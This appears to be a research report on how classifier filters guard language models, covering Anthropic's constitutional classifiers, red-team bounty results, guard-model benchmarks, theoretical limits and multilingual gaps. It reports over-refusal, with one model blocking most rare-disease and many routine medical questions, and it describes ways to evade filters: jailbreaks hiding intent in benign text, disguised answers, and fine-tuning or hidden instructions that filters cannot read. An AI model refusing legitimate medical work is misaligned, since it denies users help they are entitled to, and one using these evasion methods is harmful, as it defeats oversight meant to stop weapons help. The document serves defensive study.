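Anthropic has published details of how it builds the classifiers for its Claude models. Sharma and colleagues described the first version, which used one classifier to read the request and another to read the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pair with a single classifier that reads both together. Both versions are meant to block help with CBRN weapons.

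### From written rules to training examples

The "constitution" is a written list of what a classifier should block and what it should let through. Sharma and colleagues published one for chemical weapons. Its list of what to block covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which have few uses outside weapons. It also covers ways to evade controls on buying restricted chemicals.

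The harmless part is much longer. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as how soap and batteries work, and everyday requests, such as how to make a sandwich. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemical weapons, such as writing ransomware or making a fake ID, so the classifier learns to let those requests through.

Training on examples made from the harmless rules improved the classifiers' robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful content because the provider sets the threshold to keep false positives below a limit. If a classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry, the provider has to set a high threshold to stay below that limit, and the classifier then misses more harmful content.

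Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into training data using a version of Claude that had not been trained to refuse requests. It wrote requests in each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers then created more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones, changing the system prompt, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless text, which came from contractors and not from customer conversations.

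More variations generally made the classifiers more robust, but some synthetic data made them less effective. For the chemical weapons version, the researchers left out examples from an automated red-teaming system because its supposedly harmless requests were too close to the prohibited categories. The main advantage of synthetic data is speed. If testers find a gap, the provider can change the rules and generate new examples without collecting them by hand.

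### How the classifiers learn to score text

Both classifiers are fine-tuned language models. Sharma and colleagues built the chemical weapons version from a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that had not yet had any safety training. Starting from the safety-trained Haiku gave worse results, probably because that model already classed a broader range of content as harmful. For example, it might treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

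The input classifier gets the conversation inside a set of instructions that ends with an unfinished sentence, "The dialog was". It predicts the next word, so the probability it gives to "harmful" rather than "not harmful" can serve as a score. It also learns to block any attempt to set up a code with the model, even an innocent one, because the output classifier might not be able to read a coded answer.

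The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing, because users of a chat service see the answer as it appears. Sharma and colleagues added a small layer that turns the classifier's internal state at token *t* into a number, z_t. The sigmoid function σ converts this number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each training answer has a single label *y*, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. At every token, the classifier has to predict that label from the text so far. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

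$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}(y, p_t)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −log p_t for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes produce the largest loss. The first term of the training loss maintains the classifier's ability to predict ordinary text, and λ sets that term's weight.

The prediction p_t changes its meaning during training:

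$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s)$$

At first ω is 0, and p_t is the score at the current token. Over the first three quarters of training, ω rises to 1, and p_t becomes the highest score so far. If the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, the running maximum is 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. This matches how the filter works in use, because a low score at the fourth token can't undo a decision to stop at the third. With the maximum alone, only the highest-scoring token affects the classifier's updates, which can make training unstable, so the researchers phased it in.

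Predicting the next word was more accurate than adding a scoring layer, even for the output classifier. Sharma and colleagues still gave the output classifier a scoring layer because it made a streamed answer simpler to check.

### Choosing the thresholds

With two classifiers, the provider has to choose two thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest recall R on a set of jailbreaks, as long as the false positive rate F stayed within a limit c on each harmless test set k:

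$$\max_{\tau_{\text{in}},\,\tau_{\text{out}}} R(\tau_{\text{in}}, \tau_{\text{out}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F_k(\tau_{\text{in}}, \tau_{\text{out}}) \le c_k$$

The tightest limit was an increase of 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The limits on single WildChat requests and on OR-Bench were both 5%. Because either classifier can block a conversation, the two would have to share the 0.5-point limit if they never flagged the same harmless conversation.

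The limits depend on how many wrongly blocked requests a company will accept, which can differ by subject and model. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had chosen a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work.

Sharma and colleagues report that, with the thresholds set, the chemical weapons classifiers cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

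### Stopping an answer partway through

Because the user keeps whatever text has already arrived, a classifier could score well on complete answers and still act too late.

Sharma and colleagues tested how often an answer is already harmful by the time the output classifier blocks it. They used 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. When the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut the text off at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold. A language model then judged whether the text up to that point was harmful. It found 117 such cases, or 1.17% of all the attempts. The system did not block the other 330 answers, although some of those may have been harmless.

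The software around a classifier can also let through text that should be blocked. During Anthropic's first red-teaming programme, the classifier flagged the answers one participant obtained, but a bug let through up to 128 more tokens, about a paragraph, after each flag. As a result, the participant seemed to have beaten the whole system. Testing the classifier alone would not reveal this bug, or Microsoft's practice of delivering unfiltered answers when its filter fails.

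### Reading the request and the answer together

The three kinds of classifier differ in what they read and when:

| Classifier | What it reads | When it decides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The request and earlier turns | Before the answer starts | A request whose purpose becomes clear only in the answer |
| Output | The answer so far | At each token | An answer that makes sense only alongside the request |
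| Exchange | The whole conversation and the answer so far | Before the answer starts, then after each batch of tokens | A meaning that appears on neither side of the conversation |

The answer "Mix two parts of the first with one part of the second and leave it overnight" could be about bread dough or something dangerous. An output classifier can't distinguish these cases because it receives only the answer, but an exchange classifier can use the rest of the exchange to check what "the first" and "the second" refer to.

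An input classifier will often catch the dangerous version, because the request gives it away. But a pair of separate classifiers has a gap. For a request x and an answer y, the pair blocks the conversation if

$$S_{\text{in}}(x) > \tau_{\text{in}} \quad \text{or} \quad S_{\text{out}}(y) > \tau_{\text{out}}$$

Neither the input score nor the output score depends on both the request x and the answer y. If each looks harmless alone, the conversation gets through even if they are harmful together. An exchange classifier gives the pair a single score, S(x, y).

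Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this gap in the older pair of classifiers. Some hid the purpose of a request within a longer harmless text, and others got answers in disguised language that only the request explained. An exchange classifier helps with both because it reads the answer together with the request. A hidden purpose often becomes clear once the model starts to answer, and the exchange classifier is still checking at that point.

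The exchange classifier needed no special training. The input classifier's instructions already covered both speakers' turns, including unfinished answers, so Cunningham and colleagues reran it as the model generated its answer. They dropped the output classifier, though they note that a provider could run it alongside the exchange classifier.

This exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair, so the researchers built a cascade, in which an exchange classifier that needs less compute checks everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a more accurate one. Anything the first stage lets through never reaches the second, so they set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their internal red-teaming examples. Their final system uses an activation probe as its first stage and combines the probe's score with the second classifier's.

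### How Anthropic tested the systems

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack each system, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The testers got eight CBRN questions that the system was supposed to block. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that would get detailed answers to all eight.

To grade the answers, the researchers had a model without safeguards answer each question. A language model then turned those answers into a rubric, a checklist of the key information. For a harmless question about baking sourdough, the rubric might include the ratio of water to flour, the rising time and the oven temperature. As in the 2025 comparison, an answer succeeded if it got at least half the score of the model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

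| System | Model guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

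The ranges in the last column follow from the counts alone, on the assumption that every query had the same independent chance of success.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, even when answers needed only half the detail of the unguarded model's. By that standard, the older pair of classifiers had four, which took an average of 27 hours each to find, and the exchange classifier had one, which took 100 hours. The result for the two-stage cascade isn't directly comparable, because the paper reports only that no attack answered all eight questions in detail similar to the unguarded model's, which is harder for an attacker to achieve.

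Rubric scores are an imperfect measure of danger. In the first programme, Sharma and colleagues found that some answers scored well because they were long and full of general background, and they think many of these were much less useful than their scores suggested. A rubric could also give no credit for dangerous information that isn't on the checklist.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the first programme focused on universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. The 2026 tests partly address this by counting attacks that worked on six or seven questions, but the headline figures still exclude an attack that worked on five.

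Sharma and colleagues' reason for the focus is that making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. They illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose someone has a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance with a half-detailed one. Their best tester got full detail on six of ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of half detail. The chance of completing a step is then

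$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

For a ten-step process, the chance of success falls from about 60% with an unguarded model (0.95¹⁰) to about 7% with the guarded one (0.77¹⁰). This calculation assumes that each step is independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake. People can ask again, so the true reduction is probably smaller. The calculation also doesn't apply to harms that need only one good answer.

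### What such small counts can show

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half. The measured rate did fall by that much, but the comparison is based on only two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier and 13 in the other system. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the combined queries, so if the systems were equally easy to break, it would be expected to have three or four of the 15 vulnerabilities. In that case, it would still have two or fewer about 25% of the time by chance.

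Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, while the two older ones had 13 in 695,000. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction only about 4.5% of the time, so reading requests and answers together probably helps, as the design would suggest. The data provide almost no evidence about which of the newer systems is the most robust, because one more vulnerability in the final system would have doubled its rate to 0.010 per thousand queries, slightly above the other two.

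Even these calculations overstate certainty, because queries aren't independent. A skilled tester might succeed after a few hundred queries, while another sends 50,000 without succeeding. The result of a campaign may depend mostly on whether a few very skilled testers took part.

The tests also changed. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top reward and gave testers practice questions with their rubrics. That should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, so the newer systems may be better than their rates suggest. But the researchers also cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged some reports. They also replaced four of the eight questions. In the first programme, only four attacks succeeded on one question, while more than 30 succeeded on another, so new questions could change the rate even if the classifier stayed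 the same. The guarded model changed too, though Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

A period without successful attacks can also end quickly when new people start attacking. In the first programme, 183 active participants spent two months on an early prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues then ran a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held out for five days. By the end of the week, four participants had got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The attacks were easier than they would normally be because an automatic grader showed participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

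The two-stage cascade has a similar qualification. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Their success matters more than the difference between five vulnerabilities and two, because a determined attacker is more like those experts than the average bounty participant.

Independent testing also suggests that good classifiers make attacks slower and harder but don't rule them out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also found that the expert time needed for a jailbreak on biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended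 systems.

The added protection is also uneven across subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. This difference is roughly what one would expect if developers focused most of their effort on CBRN.

### Testers who could only write prompts

All of Cunningham and colleagues' testers attacked the models through an API, the interface that applications use to send requests. They could write any prompt they liked but, unlike customers of hosted fine-tuning, they couldn't train the guarded model.

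Part of this evidence should also apply when a customer accidentally removes a model's refusals and the customer's users then send harmful requests. The filter would face much the same kind of attack as in these tests, usually from less skilled people. Losing the refusals removes one layer of protection, but refusals stopped few of the attacks in Anthropic's 2025 comparison.

The results are much weaker evidence about a customer who trains a model to get around the filter. A tester who wants disguised answers has to explain the disguise in the prompt, where an exchange classifier can read it. A customer could instead put the explanation in the training data, which the classifier never reads during a conversation.

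Prompted disguises also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of this kind on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. This loss gives the provider some protection, since a less accurate model is less useful for making a weapon. Training the model on these disguises might reduce the loss, but the red-teaming results can't show by how much.

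## Whether small classifiers recognise hazardous technical content

A filter has to process every request and answer, so providers usually make it much smaller than the model it guards. For example, Cunningham and colleagues guarded Claude Opus 4 with a classifier built from a much smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5. The filter may lack knowledge that the larger model has, yet it has to detect when that model's answers are dangerous.

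The topic of a technical passage is rarely enough to show whether it is hazardous. A textbook passage and a weapons protocol may name the same organisms, chemicals and equipment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, argues that the danger depends on how detailed and actionable an answer is. A question about biology or cybersecurity can be safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer in full. A classifier therefore has to judge how much a passage would help someone do harm, which takes more knowledge than recognising its subject.

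### Recognising is easier than producing, up to a point

Writing a working protocol requires getting every step right, whereas a classifier makes a single decision about an existing text. That decision doesn't require checking whether the steps would work, because a provider would also block a faulty recipe for a nerve agent.

A small classifier can also learn from larger models. The Qwen3Guard classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). To label training examples for them, the team had models with up to 235 billion weights vote on whether each example was harmful.

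On general content, size seems to make little difference. The Qwen team measured F1, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of a filter's flags that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The three Qwen3Guard models, from smallest to largest, averaged 88.1%, 89.3% and 90.0% on seven English tests of prompts. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) also reports little gain from size. On one test, its classifier with 2 billion weights scored 82.5% and the one with 27 billion scored 83.0%, while GPT-4 scored 81.0%. Google had labelled that test according to its own policy, which favours its own classifiers, but the smallest ShieldGemma also beat GPT-4 on two outside tests.

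These tests mostly cover familiar harms such as abuse, threats and sexual content. Specialist requests can be much harder to judge. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) argues that a filter would need deep biological context to identify a request to "optimize a viral vector for increased transduction" as a threat. The phrase means making a modified virus deliver genes into cells more efficiently, and such requests are also routine in gene therapy.

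If a classifier can't tell the dangerous version of a request from the routine one, it will tend to let both through or block both, wherever the provider sets the threshold.

### What general-purpose guard models cover

Several companies publish guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify harmful text. A hosting provider can run one without building its own filter. Three of the best known differ considerably in what they cover:

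| Guard model | Weights | Harm categories | Where technical hazards fall | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta, 2025) | 12 billion | 14 | A category for CBRN weapons and powerful explosives; hacking under non-violent crimes | Not published |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba, 2025) | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 9 | Weapons under violence; hacking and drug production under non-violent illegal acts | 1.19 million |
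| ShieldGemma (Google, 2024) | 2, 9 or 27 billion | 6 | Firearms and explosives under dangerous content; hacking not mentioned | 10,500 |

Llama Guard 4 has the most relevant categories, but its published scores don't show how well it handles them. Meta's documentation page for the model, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, reports 69% recall and an 11% false positive rate on English answers in the company's own test set. These figures average 13 equally weighted categories, including defamation and election misinformation, which Meta says can require up-to-date facts. Recall on chemical weapons could therefore be well above or below 69%. Meta also warns that the classifier's training data may limit its judgement.

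The Qwen team paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that its classifiers wouldn't rely on superficial cues like the word "make". This prevents a crude mistake, but it doesn't teach the classifiers to distinguish a pharmacology lecture from a plan to poison someone. They would need harmless examples on the same subjects as the harmful ones to learn that.

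A provider may also want to add its own risk categories, such as toxicology. *TRACE* (2026), which compares guard models, lists the 8-billion-parameter NemotronGuard as supporting custom categories. It lists Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard as not supporting them, so a provider using one of these would probably need to train it further or add a second filter.

### Tests on medicine and biology

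Small guard models can do well on specialist requests. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion weights and ShieldGemma with 2 billion as input filters for medical queries. Both blocked more than 98% of the harmful queries. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical queries, and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. The filters read only the requests, so this test doesn't show whether they would recognise a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question.

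Their ranking also depends on the test. ShieldGemma did better on medicine, but in the Qwen team's comparison, a larger ShieldGemma scored 60.6% on prompts from HarmBench, while a larger Llama Guard 3 scored 99.0%. A provider therefore shouldn't assume a guard model will work well in one field because it works well in another.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI agents routine biology tasks and red-team tasks, and recorded whether the model declined or the provider's filter blocked the request. In most combinations of model and agent software, the filter caused more of the refusals than the model did. The red-team tasks avoided obvious warning words but still contained phrases such as "protein expression" and "DNA assembly", which a filter might recognise. Those phrases also appear in ordinary laboratory work, so a filter that reacted to them would block many legitimate requests.

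*BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often models refused to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of 100 sequences standing in for toxins and 18 of 100 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 and 37 respectively, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. If every refusal were a filter's flag, Opus 4.8 would have 71% recall and an 18% false positive rate. But these counts don't separate the filter's decisions from the model's. Screening is also a defensive task, so refusing to screen a toxin isn't clearly correct.

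The most striking results on legitimate science come from Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. They tested Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on eight sets of biomedical questions. It refused a substantial share of six of them:

| Test | Type of question | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, with images | Specialist clinical images | 8.0% |
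| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist medical exams | 12.4% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA | Biomedical research papers | 20.0% |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 41.5% |
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 99.4% |

Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any text set. On MedQA, 92.3% of Fable 5's refusals were on questions from the exam's preclinical part, which covers basic science. The refusals were hard to predict. Of three RareBench cases of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder, Fable 5 answered two and refused one.

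Okonkwo and colleagues could only send requests to the model, so they don't claim to know what caused the refusals, but a filter seems a likely explanation. Every refusal on RareBench came back with a refusal code and no text. On the MedXpertQA text questions, 39 of the 305 refused responses contained substantial clinical reasoning that the service had marked as blocked. Anthropic describes its biology classifier as targeting content that could help malicious actors, and reports that it affects fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If this classifier caused the refusals, it mistook a lot of ordinary medicine for hazardous biology.

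A low average can be consistent with such high refusal rates. If a share *s* of harmless traffic is biomedical, the overall false positive rate is

$$F = s\,F_{\text{bio}} + (1-s)\,F_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose 1% of a provider's harmless requests are biomedical, and the filter wrongly flags 10% of these and nothing else. The overall false positive rate is then 0.1%. A hospital that tunes a model for its doctors sends mostly biomedical requests, so its false positive rate would be close to 10%. Customers who fine-tune models for technical work are therefore particularly exposed to a filter's mistakes in their field, and the provider's average is a poor guide to the error rate they will see.

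### What theory says about a filter weaker than its model

Even a well-trained filter might fail because it has less computing power than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some models can't be made safe by an input filter that runs much faster than they do. In their proof, the filter's developers can send the model test prompts during training, but the filter can't use the model's weights or architecture in operation and must let most ordinary prompts through.

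The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are a cryptographic tool for hiding a message until someone has done a set amount of computation, with no shortcut. The model has enough computing time to recover a hidden instruction, but the filter doesn't. To the filter, a harmful prompt x′ then looks just like an ordinary prompt x:

$$\Pr[\text{filter blocks } x'] \approx \Pr[\text{filter blocks } x]$$

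The filter's recall on these prompts is therefore about the same as its false positive rate. If it blocks 1% of ordinary prompts, it catches about 1% of the harmful ones.

Unlike the first, a second result holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. If the model shares a secret with a malicious user, no efficient input filter can recognise that user's harmful prompts. Ball and colleagues say that such cooperation may be uncommon today. It is more plausible in hosted fine-tuning, where the customer helps to train the model.

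Output filters have more information than input filters because they can read both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues prove that output filters can also fail, even if they run for longer than the model, but their result applies only when harm is hard to judge from the text. Their example is a complex business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain clients. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to determine. A plainly written weapons protocol is closer to this easy case, at least for a filter with the relevant knowledge.

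The theorems show only that problematic models exist, so they can't be used to predict what share of harmful answers a real filter will catch. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof behaves in a contrived way, but note that apparently artificial weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks. For a hosting provider, the main implication is that no fast, external input filter can be guaranteed to work for every possible tuned model.

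Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that filters outside a model's internals can't make it safe and that intelligence can't be separated from judgement. Even if they are right, a filter that stops most attacks can still be worth running. A hosting provider also has the tuned model's weights and can monitor its internal activity, so it isn't limited to the external filters in these proofs.

### Knowledge that comes from the customer

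Fine-tuning can also teach a model technical content that was missing from its filter's training data. For example, a model tuned on a pesticide maker's laboratory records may learn about compounds and procedures that neither the base model nor the filter was trained on, as well as the company's own names for them. Its answers could then be hard for the filter to classify even though nobody has tried to disguise anything.

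Synthetic training data like Anthropic's doesn't easily solve this problem, because a model is unlikely to generate good examples about procedures it wasn't trained on. A filter larger than the tuned model may also lack the necessary information. Llama Guard 4 has about four times as many weights as Ministral-3B, one of the models Microsoft listed for tuning, but it wasn't trained on the pesticide maker's records.

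The risk depends partly on who uses the tuned model. A customer gains little from a model that repeats dangerous knowledge the customer already has. The danger is greater if other users, such as contractors, get that knowledge from the model, or if the model combines it with the base model's general knowledge of chemistry to produce something new.

The provider receives the customer's training file before it deploys the model, so it could test its filter before deployment. It could run the filter on the example answers in the file and on new answers from the tuned model, and ask a chemist to check a sample. If the filter flagged nearly everything or missed answers the chemist considered dangerous, the provider would know it needed a different threshold or filter.

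### Training a filter for one field

The best evidence that a small classifier can handle expert material comes from Anthropic's CBRN filters. Cunningham and colleagues set the Haiku-based exchange classifier's threshold so that it refused only 0.1% of WildChat conversations. It still performed well in red-teaming, even though it was protecting a much more capable model. Training on rules and examples about CBRN weapons probably helped make up for its smaller size. But the researchers didn't test Llama Guard or another general-purpose filter against the same attacks, so it's hard to say how much the specialised training contributed.

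Training on one subject can also make a classifier too suspicious of it. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar problem when they trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other political questions. Training on refusals alone raised refusals of the targeted requests from 9.47% to 84.75%, but it also raised refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look dangerous, from 2% to 74%.

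López-Ávila and colleagues then added pairs of harmful and harmless prompts about the same political subject. On new pairs, refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. The experiment changed a model's own refusals on political subjects, so it is indirect evidence about technical filters. But the same approach seems promising for science. A training set could pair a dangerous question about a toxin with a medical question that uses much of the same vocabulary, which would be more informative than pairing a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake.

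### Larger classifiers, expert review and checks on users

A provider can use a cascade to reserve a more knowledgeable classifier for difficult cases. In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage version, the second classifier used about three times as much computing per input as the first but processed only about 10% of the traffic, so it added about 30% to the first stage's computing. A second classifier that used 30 times as much computing as the first would add 300% at the same rate of escalation. To keep the increase to 30%, the provider could send it only 1% of the traffic.

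The first stage still limits what the cascade can catch:

$$\text{recall of cascade} = \Pr[\text{first flags}] \times \Pr[\text{second flags} \mid \text{first flags}]$$

In a cascade, a larger second classifier checks only the content that the first one flags. If the first classifier flags 60% of dangerous chemistry answers and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches only 57%. The larger classifier therefore helps more with false positives than with missed content. For a customer in a sensitive field, a provider could send all traffic directly to the larger classifier, though this would cost more.

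Human experts can judge cases that no classifier handles well, but they can't read many of them. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day (an invented figure), that would be 5,000 flags a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 52 people working eight-hour days. Users wouldn't wait for the result. Experts are probably more useful writing the rules, labelling difficult training examples and reviewing accounts with repeated flags.

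Expertise won't always resolve the ambiguity, because the same answer can be harmless for one person and dangerous for another. Wybitul (2025) therefore proposes checking who is asking, and stopping the answer when a user without the necessary verification asks a question that activates the model's virology expertise. Hosting companies already have contracts with their business customers, so they could approve a vaccine company for virology and keep stricter limits for everyone else. The approval would also have to cover the people who use the vaccine company's tuned model, since they may include users the hosting company has never checked.

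## Filter performance on low-resource languages, code and unusual formats

Many customers fine-tune a model for work that the base model does poorly. A bank in Ethiopia might tune one to answer in Amharic, a software company might tune one on its own code, and an insurer might tune one to summarize claims in JSON. Developers train and test most filters on ordinary English prose, so filters may be weakest on the text these customers' models write.

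### Why filters miss more outside English

One cause is a shortage of training examples, especially in low-resource languages, which have little digital text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* claims support for 119 languages and dialects, but nearly half of the training data is in Chinese or English, and the languages outside the top 13 together make up about 5%. The Qwen team translated its safety examples into only 15 additional languages, so for most of the 119, the classifier has to rely on what its base model learned from general text. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), which tests filters in Polish, Llama Guard supports only English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai.

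A filter's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually keeps common English words whole but may cut a word in a language such as Amharic or Burmese into many fragments. The filter's training data contains few examples of how those fragments combine, and the extra tokens use up its input limit sooner. If an Amharic word took four tokens and an English word took one (invented figures), a filter limited to 512 tokens could process 512 words of English but only 128 of Amharic.

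Many speakers of Hindi or Bengali type in Latin letters and mix in English words, which makes their text harder to filter. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tested language models on text like this, and most scored below 50% on harm detection. These were general-purpose models, so dedicated filters may do better.

Test sets can hide these weaknesses because many are machine-translated from English. *AprielGuard* (2025) translated its own tests into eight languages this way, citing a shortage of good multilingual ones. Translation often preserves the harmful meaning. In *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), people labeled 50 items in each of 16 languages, in both English and translation. The majority labels for the two versions agreed at 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But a translated test contains only the harms in the English original, and *SEA-Guard* (2026) points out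 that machine translation is poor for many Southeast Asian languages.

### How large the gap is

In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that models' own refusals were weaker in low-resource languages such as Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. This no longer holds for every model. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages and found that 22 of them gave harmful answers most often in English.

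Separate filters show a more consistent gap. The Qwen team compared guard models on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in many languages. The table gives F1, which combines recall and precision:

| Filter | English | Arabic | Average of 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard 8B | 95.4% | 21.1% | 35.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9% | 17.3% | 37.5% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 91.2% | 84.9% | 78.6% |
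| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 90.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1% | 88.4% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8% | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 37.6% | 44.4% | 42.7% |

NemoGuard and WildGuard perform best in English and very badly in Arabic. Arabic has plenty of text online, so the more likely cause is that their developers trained them mainly on English safety data. Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on 17 languages, including Arabic, and its performance drops far less in Arabic.

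Model size also matters more outside English. The smallest and largest Qwen3Guard models' scores differ by 2 points in English but by 12 points in the 30 other languages. A provider that picked the smallest model based on its English scores could be making a poor choice for a customer in Nairobi.

Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", which its strict mode counts as harmful and its loose mode counts as safe. Performance in other languages drops much more in loose mode than in strict mode, which suggests that the classifier often still detects a problem but with less confidence. *SingGuard* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several filters. Their flags outside English are usually correct, but they flag so little that recall falls sharply.

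The gap between English and other languages can be smaller for answers than for prompts. On translated answers, Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model in strict mode scored 78.4% in English and averaged 77.0% across eight other languages. Llama Guard 4 fell from 66.4% to 52.2%. The test covers only 17 fairly well-resourced languages, so it provides little evidence about performance in Amharic or Burmese.

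### Harms that depend on local knowledge

A filter that processes a language well may still misclassify content because what counts as harmful depends on where people speak it. In Thailand, for example, insulting the royal family has legal consequences, while criticising it is legal but offends some people. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) reports that its annotators disagreed about such cases.

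They tested more than 20 filters on prompts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. One set covered general harms from existing English tests. Another asked for misleading or harmful content about things people should not do in a particular country. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise a filter's performance across all thresholds, with 100 as the best:

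| Filter | General harms, English | General harms, local languages | Local taboos, English | Local taboos, local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | 80.0 | 74.5 | 37.6 | 30.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 | 45.5 | 40.3 |
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 | 40.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 92.6 | 84.6 | 46.0 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 90.6 | 55.0 | 45.9 |

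Every filter scored lower on general harms in the local languages than in English, by 5.7 points on average. The drop from general harms to local taboos was far larger, at about 36 points, and it was just as large in English. Part of that drop comes from the metric, because a filter that guessed at random would score about the share of harmful prompts in the test, and the local-taboo set has fewer harmful prompts. The filters did well on a third set, which mentioned local festivals, landmarks and public figures but had clear intent, so they seem to struggle more with local norms than with local names.

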